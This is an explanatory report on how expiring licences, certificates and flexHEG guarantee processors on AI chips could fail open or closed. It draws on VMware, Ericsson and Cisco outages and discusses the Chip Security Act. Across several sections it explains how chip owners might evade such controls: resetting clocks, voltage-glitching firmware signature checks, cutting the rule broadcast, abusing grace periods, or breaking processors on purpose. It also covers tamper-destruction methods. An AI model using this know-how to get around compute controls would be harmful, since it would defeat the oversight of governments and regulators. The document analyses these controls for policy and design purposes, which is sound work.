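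Until a patch was ready, VMware suggested setting the server's clock back to a date before 12 August, but warned that this could break databases, mail servers and anything else that took its time from the server. It also said its code had no "licensing backdoor" that it could open. VMware issued emergency patches within about a day and a corrected Update 2 on 14 August, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008).

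The number of affected customers is unclear. Datamation's *VMware may be hit hard by hypervisor error* repeats VMware's claim to have more than 120,000 customers, but the number affected would be lower because many wouldn't have installed the update, which was about two weeks old. In September the chief executive, Paul Maritz, wrote that VMware had removed this kind of time-out code from all its releases for businesses and would not use it again, according to The Register's *Maritz apologises to VMware customers again* (2008).

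Ericsson's expired certificate affected far more people. On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in a reported 11 countries failed (TelecomTV, *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks*). The networks used Ericsson's SGSN-MME, core network equipment that keeps track of phones and controls their connections. Ericsson's initial analysis found an expired certificate in two versions of the software (*Update on software issue impacting certain customers*, 2018).

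In Japan the failure lasted 4 hours and 25 minutes and affected about 30.6 million lines, according to a SoftBank timeline on the communications ministry's website. SoftBank's engineers took 2 hours and 15 minutes to find the faulty equipment and started updating its software 28 minutes later. Meanwhile, phones that had lost 4G moved to the older 3G network and overloaded it.

In Britain, customers of the operator O2 reported problems from 5:30 a.m. (Pham, 2018, *O2 data services back online with compensation inbound*). O2 restored 3G at about 9:30 p.m. and 4G at about 3:30 the next morning, about 22 hours after the first reports. City A.M.'s *O2 restores 3G and 4G services after Ericsson software issue* puts the number of people affected at up to 32 million, including customers of four other brands that use O2's network.

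The root certificate for several older models of Cisco's vEdge, a router that links a company's offices under the direction of central controllers, expired on 9 May 2023 at 06:57 UTC. The routers' own certificates were valid until January 2038, but they depended on a chain of other certificates leading up to the root. A former employee of Viptela, which developed the routers before Cisco bought it, explains in Futuriom's *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023) that root chains often expire sooner than device certificates and that somebody has to track them.

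A router that lost contact with its controllers could keep passing traffic until a timer ran out. Restarting the router reset the timer, and the router then couldn't reconnect, so Cisco told customers not to restart anything. If they already had, a technician needed direct access to the router to set its clock back to 5 May, wait for it to reconnect, and then correct the clock. Cisco released software with updated certificates within days. It didn't say how many routers were affected, though Futuriom quotes a customer with several sites down.

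| Equipment | What expired | Known extent | Repair | What the maker did with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESX 3.5, 2008 | Time limit left in the code | Unknown, below 120,000 customers | Patch within about a day | Removed it |
| Ericsson SGSN-MME, 2018 | Certificate in two software versions | Up to 32 million people in Britain, 30.6 million lines in Japan | New software | Withdrew the faulty versions, no announced change to the check |
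| Cisco vEdge, 2023 | Root certificate | Unknown | New software, clock set back on restarted routers | Kept it, with new certificates |

Redundant equipment gives little protection when a certificate expires. SoftBank had centres in western and eastern Japan that backed each other up, but its 4G switches failed across the country at once. Both devices in a high-availability pair will likewise fail in the same second if they hold the same certificate. These failures can happen without an attacker, and the maker can read the expiry date off the certificate years in advance.

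### When a maker can safely ignore the date

Cisco has relaxed a different expiry check. Many of its products hold a Secure Unique Device Identifier (SUDI), a factory-installed certificate proving that the device is a genuine Cisco product with a particular serial number. These certificates originally lasted ten years or until 14 May 2029, whichever came first. Omar Santos of Cisco says the company now issues certificates that are valid until December 2099.

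Customers can't replace the old certificates, so Cisco changed the software that checks them. Recent versions of its controllers accept an expired SUDI certificate if it is genuine and otherwise valid (Cisco, 2021). The change didn't protect the vEdge routers, which depended on a different certificate and failed two years later.

Ignoring the expiry date on a SUDI certificate weakens security only slightly, because a router's identity doesn't change with age and the signature still shows that the router is genuine. It does, however, give a stolen key a longer useful life. VMware gave up even less security, since nobody had meant the time limit to apply to paying customers.

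Expiry matters more in a licence that a government uses to control a chip, because the government's opinion of the owner might change even though the chip's identity doesn't. The end date makes the owner come back for another decision. If the issuer told chips to accept expired licences during an outage, owners who had lost their permission could also keep using their chips. A licence valid until 2099 would outlast the chip, so its owner would never have to renew it.

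Companies that suffer an outage are likely to press for such changes. O2 refunded its contract customers two days' charges, and ITPro's *O2 outage* reports that O2 would seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. ISPreview reports that the regulator Ofcom also examined the outage under a law that requires operators to protect the availability of their networks. Both companies had a financial or legal reason to prefer a check that interrupted service less often, and neither faced a similar bill for whatever harm the certificate prevented.

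### From a firmware update to updatable rules

The proposals for licensing AI chips date mainly from 2024. That January, researchers at the American research organisations RAND and the Center for a New American Security separately published reports on building controls into AI chips, partly to make export restrictions easier to enforce. In April, James Petrie described a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. It relied on security features that he thought Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already had. He acknowledged that someone with physical access to the chip might defeat it.

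*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop in August 2024, treats offline licensing as a future option if the risks warrant it or the chip's owner is less trusted. With offline licensing, a chip can check its licence without a network connection.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which an auditable "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant casing monitors how the chip is used. Parties named in advance could authorize changes to the rules the processor applies. The report also includes firmware licensing as a relatively simple option, in which the chip needs occasional authorization from its manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could renew each licence only if auditors received evidence that the owner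 had followed the rules.

### How a chip would check its licence

A basic scheme would work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in the chip's firmware. With this key the chip can check the issuer's signature but can't produce one.
2. The issuer writes a licence that names the chip and sets a limit, such as an end date, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret.
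3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It is a small file, so a technician could carry it into a disconnected data centre on a memory stick.
4. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and a serial number, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence. If they are all valid, the chip accepts work.
5. Before the limit, the owner obtains another licence. Otherwise the chip stops accepting work or slows down.

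The chip needs a trustworthy way to measure how much of the licence is left. VMware and Cisco both told customers to get around an expiry by changing the clock, and any chip owner could try the same. Petrie and Aarne therefore include accurate timekeeping among their design goals. The chip would need a clock that its owner can't reset and that keeps running, or can recover the right time securely, after a loss of power.

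A designer could avoid clocks by counting the chip's processing cycles. A 90-day licence for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would allow about 13 quadrillion cycles, and the chip would store the running total in memory that its owner can't rewrite. An idle chip uses hardly any of its licence, so if the owner ran it half the time, the licence would last 180 days. An owner who expected to lose permission could also save licensed cycles for later. A limit on cycles restricts the amount of computing more directly than a date does, but the issuer can't know what day a withdrawn permission will end.

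Owners could also look for a flaw in the firmware. The issuer can have the manufacturer fix the flaw, but an owner who benefits from it would rather keep the old version. Petrie and Aarne describe two existing protections. Secure Boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection rejects any version older than a minimum stored in the chip's secure memory. If each new licence required the latest firmware, owners would have to install the fix to keep their chips running after the current licence expired.

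These protections can fail under physical attack. In the most common attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware. The attacker would have to repeat this on each chip, which is a serious obstacle for someone with 10,000 chips but may not be for a government.

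The vEdge routers suggest that a chip could reject a licence with 60 days left if the issuer's signing key depends on a chain of certificates and one higher in the chain has expired. The designers could avoid this by having chips check the issuer's key directly, but replacing that key after a theft would then require new firmware.

The timing of the licence check also matters. VMware's software checked when a customer started or moved a virtual machine, so machines that were already running kept working. If an AI chip checked its licence only at the start of a job, an expiry wouldn't interrupt jobs in progress, but an owner could start a months-long training run the day before the licence expired.

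### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence is valid for a period V and the owner renews it every R, with R shorter than V. In the worst case, the issuer's systems fail just before a renewal is due, when the chip's licence has V − R left. The issuer can therefore be down for up to V − R without any chip stopping.

If the issuer instead decides to withdraw permission, it refuses the next renewal. A chip that renewed just before the decision can run for another V, and one that was about to renew can run for V − R. The average remaining time is V − R/2 if the decision comes at a random point in the cycle.

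The same V − R appears in both cases because the chip can detect only that no new licence has arrived. Each extra day the chip runs to tolerate a broken issuer also gives a day of computing to an owner who has lost permission. A signed cancellation message would distinguish the two cases, but the owner of a disconnected chip could withhold the message.

| Licence valid for (V) | Renewed every (R) | Issuer can be down for | Withdrawal takes effect after |
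|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 to 90 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 20 to 30 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 to 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Not at all | 0 to 10 minutes |

The last two rows come from a suggestion that the researcher Davidad makes in *flexHEG*, a talk about the kind of system Petrie and Aarne describe. He wants authorities to be able to change the chips' rules "like every 10 minutes maybe" to respond to an AI emergency. A one-way broadcast could deliver the rules, so the chips would never have to send anything out.

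Davidad doesn't say that a chip should stop when an update fails to arrive. A chip that kept its old rules until new ones came would continue working through an outage, much as Cloudflare's software now goes on using its last good configuration. But its owner could then avoid an emergency rule by unplugging the antenna. To prevent this, the rules would have to expire, and if they expired after ten minutes, a single missed broadcast would stop every chip.

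Even with rules that lasted 30 minutes, a three-hour outage like Google's in June 2025 would have idled all the chips for about two and a half hours. To keep the chips running through a 22-hour outage like O2's, the rules would have to last 22 hours and 10 minutes, but then the system could no longer force a quick response from an owner who had cut off the signal.

### What the outages and the delay would cost

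In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 AI chips that each earn $2 an hour, and the issuer has one 24-hour outage a year. Under the 90-day scheme, the outage stops no chips. Under the 30-minute rules, the chips are idle for about 23.6 hours, which costs the owner about $472,000.

Suppose also that the issuer withdraws one data centre's permission each year. The owner could keep using the chips for an average of 75 more days, or 1,800 hours, under the 90-day scheme, compared with 25 minutes under the 30-minute scheme. With only one data centre, the 30-minute scheme would be worth its cost if the unpermitted use did more than about $260 of harm an hour. But an issuer with 100 such data centres would idle all of them to stop one, which raises the break-even harm to about $26,000 an hour.

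A seven-day licence with daily renewal does better than either in this example. It survives the 24-hour outage and cuts the delay after a withdrawal from 75 days to six and a half. In general, V − R should be a little longer than the issuer's longest plausible outage, because any time beyond that only helps owners who have lost permission. Daily renewal is easy over a network, but someone might have to carry a file into an isolated site every day. Such a site would probably need a longer R, and therefore a longer V.

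The issuer can also spread out renewal dates. Suppose a government agency issues the licences under the 30-day scheme and closes for 25 days in a budget dispute. If all the chips renewed on the same day, either all or none would stop during the closure, depending on the date. If renewals were spread evenly over each 10-day cycle, half the chips would have stopped by the end of the closure. Spreading renewals also reduces the rush when the agency reopens. Google had a similar problem in June 2025, when restarting programs overloaded a database during the company's recovery from an outage.

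Having several issuers would help more if some could act without the others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes to a chip's rules should need approval from a sufficient number of parties chosen in advance, and licences could work the same way. Suppose three governments each run an issuing service that is available 99% of the time and fails independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Licences available | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip |
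|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.03% | One |
| Any two | 99.97% | Two |
| Any one | 99.9999% | Three |

If all three signatures are required, an outage at any one service stops licensing, and each government has a veto over every chip. The two-signature rule is much more reliable and removes the single veto, but it lets two allied governments license a chip that the third wanted to stop. If all three services shared a certificate, its expiry could still take them down together, as an expired Ericsson certificate did to networks on different continents.

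How much idle time owners would accept is both a political and a technical question. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% increase in cost would be a significant burden in typical scenarios, or 5% if regulations require the system. If lost hours count the same way as added cost, 1% is about three and a half days of stopped chips a year, including stoppages caused by broken checking hardware. Davidad's specification is stricter in one respect, because it lets the system limit availability only under policies that the authorities have disclosed. If the licence issuer crashed, chips would stop under a disclosed expiry rule, though nobody would have decided to stop them.

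He also suggests that an update should be able to rule out certain future policies permanently. An issuer could use this to promise owners never to require renewal more often than, say, once a week. The issuer would give up the ability to respond quickly in an emergency, but owners would have less reason to fear that a later government would turn a weekly licence into a ten-minute one. The Chip Security Act's bar on kill switches reflects a similar fear.

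### Slowing a chip down instead

An expired licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it. Nvidia's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one graphics chip. According to Nvidia's user guides, a virtual machine without a licence runs normally at first, then loses performance until it obtains one. The user notices the slowdown and has a reason to fix it, so the lapse doesn't go unreported for weeks as an unnoticed bypass can. However, Nvidia loses only some licence fees in the meantime, a much smaller loss than a government licensing AI chips would be worried about.

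Suppose a chip with an expired licence runs at a tenth of its normal speed. If the value of the owner's work and the harm from unpermitted use were both proportional to speed, the total loss per hour would be 0.9 × D + 0.1 × H, where D is the hourly loss from stopping the chip and H is the hourly harm from running it at full speed. That total always lies between D and H, so throttling could never be better than both stopping the chip and running it at full speed.

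Throttling helps if the most valuable work needs little computing, or if the worst harm needs a lot. Suppose D and H are both $20,000 an hour, and the chips are slowed to a tenth of their speed. Suppose also that the owner can still do 40% of the work by value, by keeping essential services running and postponing the rest, and that the harm falls to 1% because nobody can train a large model that slowly. The cost is then 60% of $20,000 plus 1% of $20,000, or $12,200 an hour, compared with $20,000 for either stopping the chips or leaving them at full speed. The 1% is the weaker assumption, because an owner with many chips could combine them to recover some of the lost speed, and someone running an existing dangerous model might need only a few chips.

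The flexHEG reports of 2025 discuss a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of fallback rules that would throttle a chip without stopping it. They also raise the strong objection that the issuer couldn't patch flaws in these rules without the users' cooperation. An owner who found a way to get full speed under the baseline rules would have no reason to install the correction, and the issuer couldn't force them to by withholding a new licence, because the chip would keep running without one.

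The fallback could have its own end date. A chip might run at full speed for seven days after its last licence, then at a tenth of its speed until day 90, and then stop. If chips renewed their licences daily, the issuer could be down for six days without slowing any chip and for 89 days without stopping one. If an owner lost permission, their chips would slow down within a week. An owner who found a flaw in the fallback rules could use it for at most 83 days, unless the flaw also let them change the end date.

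## Guarantee processors on AI chips: what a fault would stop

In one of the designs that Petrie and Aarne propose, the chip stops when its licence expires, as intended, but it also stops if the hardware that checks the licence breaks.

In the flexHEG system, the guarantee processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing called a secure enclosure. For stronger guarantees, the design adds an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must cross. The interlock is an inline device like an IPS, but it sits in front of one AI chip instead of an office network.

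### The only path into the chip

A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Each chip on its own seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so a processor that monitored one chip's arithmetic would reveal little about the run. An interlock monitors which chips exchange data and can block the exchange. It can also work without details of the AI chip's internal design, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal them.

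The interlock has to handle more data the closer it sits to the chip's core. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink to nearby chips, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network.

The network card, which links a server to the rest of the data centre, is the easiest place for an interlock, and Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Amazon already fits its own network cards to racks of Nvidia chips. But the large cloud companies have built their own encryption and network management around these cards, so changing them would be costly. An interlock on the card would also miss the NVLink traffic between chips in the same rack.

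The interlocks would encrypt the traffic between chips. A group of chips would start work in roughly this way:

1. The operator declares which chips may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to, either in a local table or by asking an outside governance system for permission.
3. It generates a random session key and loads it into the interlock's encryption hardware.
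4. It sends that session key to the approved chips, encrypted so that only they can read it.
5. The receiving processors load the key into their own interlocks and can then decrypt the sender's data.

### Why a bypass relay wouldn't help

A bypass relay works for an IPS because the computers on either side can read each other's packets without it. If a designer put a similar relay around a failed interlock, the AI chip behind it would receive encrypted data that it couldn't read, because the keys are in the interlock. Anything the chip sent would arrive at the other chips unencrypted, and their interlocks would reject it because it lacked a valid authentication code. The chip therefore couldn't take part in the training run, even with the link up.

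The encrypting interlock therefore fails closed because of how it is built, and no setting can change that. A designer could make it fail open by giving the AI chip its own copy of the keys, or by letting other interlocks accept unencrypted data from a failed neighbour. But either change would let the owner escape the checks by cutting power to the interlock.

Two less demanding versions are also less strict. In one, the interlock only reads the data as it passes through a buffer and leaves encryption to other hardware. In the other, which Petrie and Aarne suggest, the interlock authenticates a random sample of the traffic, and none of the traffic is encrypted. A relay could keep a chip working in both versions, because other chips could still read its data. With sampling, the other interlocks would soon detect that valid signatures had stopped arriving, and the designer would have to decide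 how they should respond. The lighter load could matter, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power.

An outage of the outside governance system can also stop work. Chips that already hold session keys could continue, much as VMware's running virtual machines did in 2008, but a replacement chip would have to wait for permission. Suppose a run has a chip fault every 10 hours on average and can't continue without a replacement. If the governance system is down for 24 hours, the run will be stopped for about 15 of them on average. An operator could avoid most of this downtime by getting approval for spare chips at the start, and a local table of keys would remove the dependence on the outside system.

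### Checks off the data path

A guarantee processor can also monitor the chip from outside its data path. One existing flexHEG prototype measures the chip's power use at high resolution, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. Petrie and Aarne discuss other options, including a device in a spare expansion slot that reads the AI chip's memory and a replacement for the module that manages the server.

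If such a device fails, the chip continues working, just as traffic continues when a passive sensor loses power. The owner loses only the evidence for that period. This matters if the owner has to account for all of its computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could show it hasn't trained a forbidden model by producing signed records of permitted work that add up to its data centre's full capacity. A broken monitor would leave some of that capacity unexplained.

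Side measurements are also easier to fake. Petrie and Aarne warn that readings from a server-management module may be easier to falsify because the module isn't on the main data path. A monitor with no control over the chip also can't prevent a violation. If designers let it cut the chip's power, they would again have to decide what happens when the monitor breaks.

### Power cuts, faults and alarms

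The proposed responses range from a pause to the destruction of the chip.

| Event | Proposed response | Can the chip work again? |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power fails | Battery keeps the tamper sensors running | Yes, when power returns |
| Battery fails too | Same as for tampering | Not if the response destroys the chip |
| Guarantee processor fails | Chip stops, unless other processors can outvote the faulty one | Yes, after a repair or replacement |
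| Work breaks a rule | Block communications or limit power | Yes |
| Tamper alarm, true or false | Erase secret keys, and optionally disable the chip | Not if the response disables it |

Bypass relays were built for power cuts, but a power cut causes the least trouble here. The AI chip loses power too, so a bypass would have nothing to keep running.

The tamper sensors need power at all times, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the device and open it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a battery, the loss of which would itself trigger the tamper response. A chip that spends too long in a warehouse could therefore destroy itself. If the batteries last two weeks and a flood cuts a data centre's power for three weeks, every chip in the building would be lost. A battery outside the enclosure would be easier to replace. Another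 option, which needs no battery, is to derive a secret key from the physical properties of the casing, but reading the key can take seconds and may be too slow to catch some attacks.

When the guarantee processor fails, the chip stops because nothing can approve its work. A worn-out part affects one device, but a faulty software update could affect every device at once, as happened with Google's Service Control in June 2025. Google recovered by switching off the new code, but rollback protection would stop an operator from returning a guarantee processor to its previous version. The authorities would have to sign a new release, and if several governments must approve each update, the chips would stay idle until enough governments had signed. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues lists recovery from a bad update as an open problem. Chips could always fall back on the baseline ruleset, which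 might give them something to run in the meantime.

A guarantee processor should respond to a rule violation without damaging the chip. It might block an operation that would take a training run over its permitted size, stop the chip from communicating, or limit its power. An error could trigger the same response when no rule has been broken. Suppose the processor checks a 90-day run every hour and wrongly reports a violation once in 10,000 checks. The run then has a 19% chance of at least one false stop. If each stop takes three days to clear up, the average loss is 0.7% of the run. With one error in 1,000 checks, the average loss is 7%.

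A false stop could be awkward to clear up, because the developer may not want to reveal its work to prove that the work was allowed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could reproduce the error with harmless work and show that to the authorities instead. They also describe software that lets developers run only permitted kinds of work, which avoids false alarms but restricts what developers can do.

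A tamper alarm has more serious consequences. The enclosure would erase the secret keys, and if the aim is to enforce future rules, it would also disable the AI chip permanently. The proposed methods are:

- microscopic fuses spread throughout the chip, which the alarm would set for good
- capacitors that discharge a damaging voltage into the chip
- nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the chip's components

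Davidad says that a chip under physical attack "should fail bricked", meaning that it becomes useless and holds no readable data. He wants the authorities to keep control over what the chip can run even if its owner has covert help from a foreign government.

A false tamper alarm destroys the chip just as a real one does. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips costing $30,000 each, and one in 1,000 has a false alarm each year. The owner would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million or 0.1% of the fleet's value, which a large company could tolerate. But a shared cause could do far more damage. Some of the proposed sensors detect high temperatures and rapid temperature changes, and AI chips run hot. If a cooling failure set off the alarms on 5,000 chips at once, the owner would lose $150 million.

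Petrie and Aarne want several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. That makes false alarms more likely, because any one sensor can cause them. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms but also help an attacker who could disable all but one.

A reversible response would make mistakes less harmful. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could erase the data the chip needs to start up. A manufacturer might be able to restore that data after a false alarm, but so might an attacker who obtained a copy. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee could leak the firmware needed to revive a whole fleet. A casing that only shows evidence of tampering destroys nothing, but the owner can keep using an opened chip until an inspector notices.

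### How much interruption owners would accept

Availability is among the design goals. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms from the tamper sensors and rule checks should be rare, and that the system shouldn't substantially reduce the AI chip's reliability. They give no target rate for either. They guess that a cost increase would be burdensome at 1–2% typically, 5% under regulation, and 20% if there is high-level support for the system.

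If lost computing counts towards those figures, encrypting NVLink traffic would use up 3% before anything broke, unless dedicated hardware made it cheaper.

### Faults in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with its own guarantee processor, and each processor has a mean time between failures of one million hours. That is about 114 years, so the owner of a single chip would probably never see a fault. Across the fleet, a processor would fail every 10 hours on average, or 216 failures in a 90-day run.

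One failure can hold up all the chips, because each needs results from the others. The operator has to replace the failed unit, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If each recovery takes 30 minutes, the 216 faults take up 108 hours, or 5% of the run. If it takes five minutes, they take up 18 hours, or 0.8%. An operator that recovers quickly might therefore barely notice faults that a slower one would find unacceptable.

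Training runs are already interrupted often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. That is one every 2.8 hours, or one per 44,500 chip-hours. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

At that rate, a 100,000-chip run would be interrupted every 27 minutes even without guarantee processors. An operator who needed 30 minutes to recover would never make progress. Even at five minutes each, the interruptions would take up about 19% of a 90-day run, compared with 0.8% for those caused by the hypothetical guarantee processors. Adding the processors would raise the number of interruptions by about 4%.

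Meta's figure dates from 2024 and covers one cluster, so it is a poor guide to the failure rate of newer chips. It still suggests that anyone running a fleet this large must already have fast recovery or much more reliable hardware. Designers of guarantee processors can also use it as a limit, because a device that failed once every 44,500 hours instead of once every million would double the interruptions per chip that Meta saw.

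In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The chip would then stop only if a second processor failed before someone replaced the first.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes another arrangement for countries that don't trust each other. Two rival blocs would each supply a processor, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. The table applies the invented failure rate to all three arrangements, assuming that it takes 720 hours to replace a faulty processor in a group of three.

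| Processors per chip | Stops in 90 days | Share of run lost, 30 minutes each | Share of run lost, 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 216 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Two that must agree | 432 | 10% | 1.7% |
| Three that vote | About 1 | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |

The calculation makes voting look very good, but it leaves out any fault that affects all three processors. If they run the same faulty update, they will all crash, just as two identical devices in a high-availability pair would. Using different manufacturers protects against a flaw in one factory's hardware but not against a mistake in the shared rules. Traffic also still passes through a single interlock, and if that breaks, the chip stops even if all three processors are working.

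If two processors must agree, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Aarne and Petrie say that overhead could rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost and that this wouldn't be fatal to the proposal. The extra downtime in the table would be in addition to that cost.

### Spares inside a sealed casing

If each chip has its own enclosure, a technician can simply swap the whole unit when a chip fails, as happens now. But designers could probably produce a larger enclosure sooner, because it wouldn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold a tray of several chips or a whole rack.

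An enclosure would be more secure if it were never opened after sealing, because an attacker could pass off tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips inside, just as solid-state drives include spare memory. In a hypothetical example, each chip has an 8% chance of failing permanently within four years.

| Chips needed in the enclosure | Spares | Extra chips bought | Chance of still having enough after four years |
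|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 95% |
| 72 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 72 | 10 | 14% | 94% |

A rack needs proportionally fewer spares than a tray because failures average out over more chips. The owner would have had to replace about 8% of the chips over four years even without a seal, so sealing the rack adds roughly six percentage points to the cost. That is more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept under regulation, though the failure rate in this example could easily be too high or too low.

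Using spare chips also requires a network that can route around dead ones. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

A single guarantee processor could manage all the chips in a rack. The fleet of 100,000 would then need about 1,390 processors and have about three processor failures in 90 days instead of 216. But each failure would stop 72 chips, and spare AI chips would not help. The enclosure would need spare processors too, or the owner would have to scrap the rack.

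### Who pays for a failure and who gains

A company that puts an IPS in its own network usually bears much of the exposure cost, H, as well as the downtime cost, D, so it wants the check to work. The owner of a controlled AI chip bears D but little of H, and might also earn money from work that the control forbids.

Call that gain G, in dollars per hour, and let s be the share of H that the owner bears. For each hour that the check is down,

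owner's cost of failing closed = D

owner's cost of failing open = s × H − G

If G is larger than s × H, the second cost is negative, and the owner makes money whenever the check fails.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that earn $2 an hour each, so D is $20,000. H is $50,000, the owner bears 2% of it, and forbidden work would earn an extra $5,000 an hour. If the chips fail closed, the owner loses $20,000 an hour. If they fail open, the owner gains $4,000 an hour and other people lose $49,000.

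If the check has 99.9% availability and fails only by accident, the chips run unchecked for 8.76 hours a year, causing $438,000 of harm. But this owner has a reason to make the check fail every hour of the year, which would raise the harm to $438 million. Inducing a failure in a network device required an outside attacker who could reach it, whereas this owner already has physical access to the chips.

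Failing closed removes the owner's motive to break the guarantee processor, because an owner who breaks it loses $20,000 an hour and gains nothing. This is the main argument for an interlock that can't be bypassed, and it holds even when an accidental outage would cost more than the harm it prevents.

Most owners would not necessarily cheat, since staff might report them and a company caught cheating could lose far more than it gained. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company under domestic regulation would break the rules only if it thought it could avoid detection, and would involve only a few trusted employees. They cite Volkswagen as an example of a larger deception, in which dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A state that owned the chips and had openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands of experts to defeat the hardware.

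Failing closed creates a different danger for such owners, because a rival state could hide a flaw in the design and later use it to stop their chips. Petrie and Aarne also raise the possibility of subtler sabotage, such as introducing unpredictable errors into the owner's work. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That would protect the chips from permanent destruction, but a hidden flaw in the processor could still stop them from working.

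### Could some chips run unchecked?

The remedies below are speculative, and their figures are invented.

A regulator could let a limited number of chips run unchecked while they await repair. With one fault every 10 hours and a 720-hour wait for repairs, about 72 of the 100,000 chips would be unchecked at any time, so a cap of 100 would allow for normal variation. To enforce the cap, the regulator could require a signed code to open the bypass on each chip and have no more than 100 codes in force at a time.

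A hundred chips are too few to train a large model quickly. Training Llama 3 took 16,000 chips 54 days, and 100 of them would need about 24 years. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 less capable chips in 56 days, and 100 of those would need a little over three years. Newer chips would shorten both times.

The allowance would do more harm if the danger came from running an existing model, since that takes far fewer chips than training one. It would do even more harm if the purpose were to keep a model secret, because compromising a single device could be enough to steal it, as Petrie and Aarne note. An owner could also break some chips deliberately, since 72 accidental faults under a cap of 100 would usually leave room for 28 more.

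The owner would gain little from the allowance. An unchecked chip has no session keys, so it couldn't rejoin the training run and could do only separate work. At $2 an hour, 72 chips would earn about $311,000 over 90 days, or 0.07% of what the fleet earns. The interruptions would cost $3.6 million at five minutes each and $21.6 million at 30 minutes. The owner would do better to keep about 100 spare chips with working guarantee processors, at a cost of roughly 0.1% of the fleet, and switch to them quickly.

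A short grace period would help more. If the guarantee processor failed but the interlock's encryption hardware still worked, the interlock could keep using its existing session keys for ten minutes while the operator saved the model and moved the failed chip's work to a spare. If that cut the lost time per fault from 30 minutes to five, it would save 90 hours in a 90-day run, worth $18 million.

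An owner could try to abuse the grace period by making every processor fail at once. That would give 100,000 chips ten minutes each, or about 16,700 chip-hours, which is less than a thousandth of what it took to train Llama 3. To stop the owner from doing this repeatedly, the interlock would need its own timer and a limit of, say, one grace period a month. The grace period wouldn't help if the whole network card failed.

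The regulator could also pay owners for the hours lost to faults in hardware it requires. For the fleet in the example, with five-minute recoveries, this would cost about $3.6 million per run. Owners would have less reason to press for a bypass, and the regulator would have a reason to buy reliable processors and avoid careless updates. The payment would have to be slightly less than the chips normally earn, or an owner with idle chips could profit by breaking the processors on them. Owners should also have to hand over each failed unit for inspection before being paid, because a company that had tampered with a few chips might otherwise report them as faulty or lost.

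## The Chip Security Act: a control written to report and not to stop

Guarantee processors exist only as designs and early prototypes, and the schemes for licensing AI chips are still proposals. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, has come much closer to taking effect. One of its first backers wanted smuggled chips to stop working, but by the end of June 2026 the bill required only a way to verify that exported chips hadn't gone to the wrong country. It left the Commerce Department, which runs most US export controls, to decide whether anyone had to report a failed check.

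### From disabling chips to locating them

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, spoke of preventing chips from booting if they lacked an export licence. Like offline licensing, this control would have failed closed. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* called it a "kill switch" that would make the chips useless if they ended up in China.

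The bills that followed were milder. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with Foster as a cosponsor. Both gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Export licence holders would have to promptly report any "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or had a damaged or disabled security mechanism.

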